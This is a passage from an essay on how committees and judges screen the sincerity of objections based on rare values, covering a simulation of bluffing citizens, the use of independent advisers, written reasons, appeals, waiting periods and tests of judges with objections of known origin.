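Beltoft and colleagues tested their process with a simulation in which 1,000 citizens propose provisions and contest them. The simulation specifies in advance which provisions people genuinely disagree about, so the committee's mistakes can be counted. When every citizen was honest, the committee recognised 82 per cent of the genuine disagreements that citizens brought to it. When dishonest citizens contested every provision they reviewed, the figure fell to 46 per cent, averaged over populations ranging from entirely honest to entirely dishonest.

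The committee could handle only 20 items a round, so false claims took up places that real ones needed, even though the committee wasn't fooled by them. Even with no dishonest citizens, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end. Bluffers can therefore hurt sincere objectors just by filling the queue, and adding reviewers may help more than improving lie detection.

The simulation overstates how well a committee would judge objections based on rare values. In the simulation, each honest committee member recognises a genuine disagreement 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, so their mistakes largely cancel out in a vote of 50 people. If none of the 50 had heard of the river belief, they would probably all make the same mistake and vote the wrong way.

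### If a judge still decides

Some designers will keep a sincerity screen anyway, for instance because blocked plans leave people in danger and bluffing is common. They can make the screen less likely to dismiss people with rare values.

The most useful change is probably to involve an adviser who knows the value behind the objection. In the earlier example, learning how many sincere objectors share the river belief was alone enough to raise a judge's estimate of sincerity from 4 to 80 per cent. The adviser could be an anthropologist, a priest or a believer from another valley, as long as they receive none of the money at stake. An objector who is bluffing may choose a friend, so the judge could instead pick the adviser at random from several names.

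Judges should also give written reasons, and show the objector a draft before deciding. The objector can answer a specific reason like "The objector once helped to dig an irrigation ditch", but not a general impression like "The objector did not seem credible". Written reasons also give a second judge something to examine, as the transcript did in Corrine Brown's case.

An appeal helps much more if the second judge understands the belief that the first one misread. In the earlier example of partly shared errors, one judge dismisses a sincere river believer 30 per cent of the time, mostly because of a misreading that other judges from the same background may share. If two judges from that background must agree to dismiss, the figure falls only to about 21 per cent. If the second judge understands the belief, it falls to about 4 per cent. Appeals also help bluffers. If each judge independently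 catches 75 per cent of them, only 56 per cent are caught by both.

The appeal has to finish before anybody moves the river. Meanwhile, the planners can take any step they could later undo, such as surveying the new course or putting up temporary flood barriers. A fixed deadline for the appeal would limit how much a bluffer could demand for ending the delay.

A pause can also filter out objections that people haven't thought through. In February 2010, the Swiss federal government decided that officials would wait four weeks before ruling on any application for civilian service that a soldier filed while serving. Applications from recruit schools then fell sharply. The pause seems to have discouraged recruits from leaving on impulse, but some sincere recruits may also have given up, and a pause wouldn't deter a bluffer who is willing to wait.

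Someone should also test the judges on objections whose origin is known. Researchers who interview river believers with nothing to win, as suggested earlier, could ask each of them to write an objection. They could then pay other people to write objections that imitate the belief as convincingly as possible, as Velutharambath and colleagues paid people to argue for things they didn't believe. Both sets could be mixed into the judges' ordinary work.

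Such a test needs roughly 59 sincere objections based on the same value, all correctly accepted, to give reasonable confidence that the judge's error rate for that value is below 5 per cent. A judge who wrongly dismisses 5 per cent of sincere river objections would still have about a 5 per cent chance of accepting all 59. Written objections are also easier to stage than live hearings, and judges may behave better if they suspect a test. Researchers could look for values they haven't heard of among the objections that judges have already dismissed.
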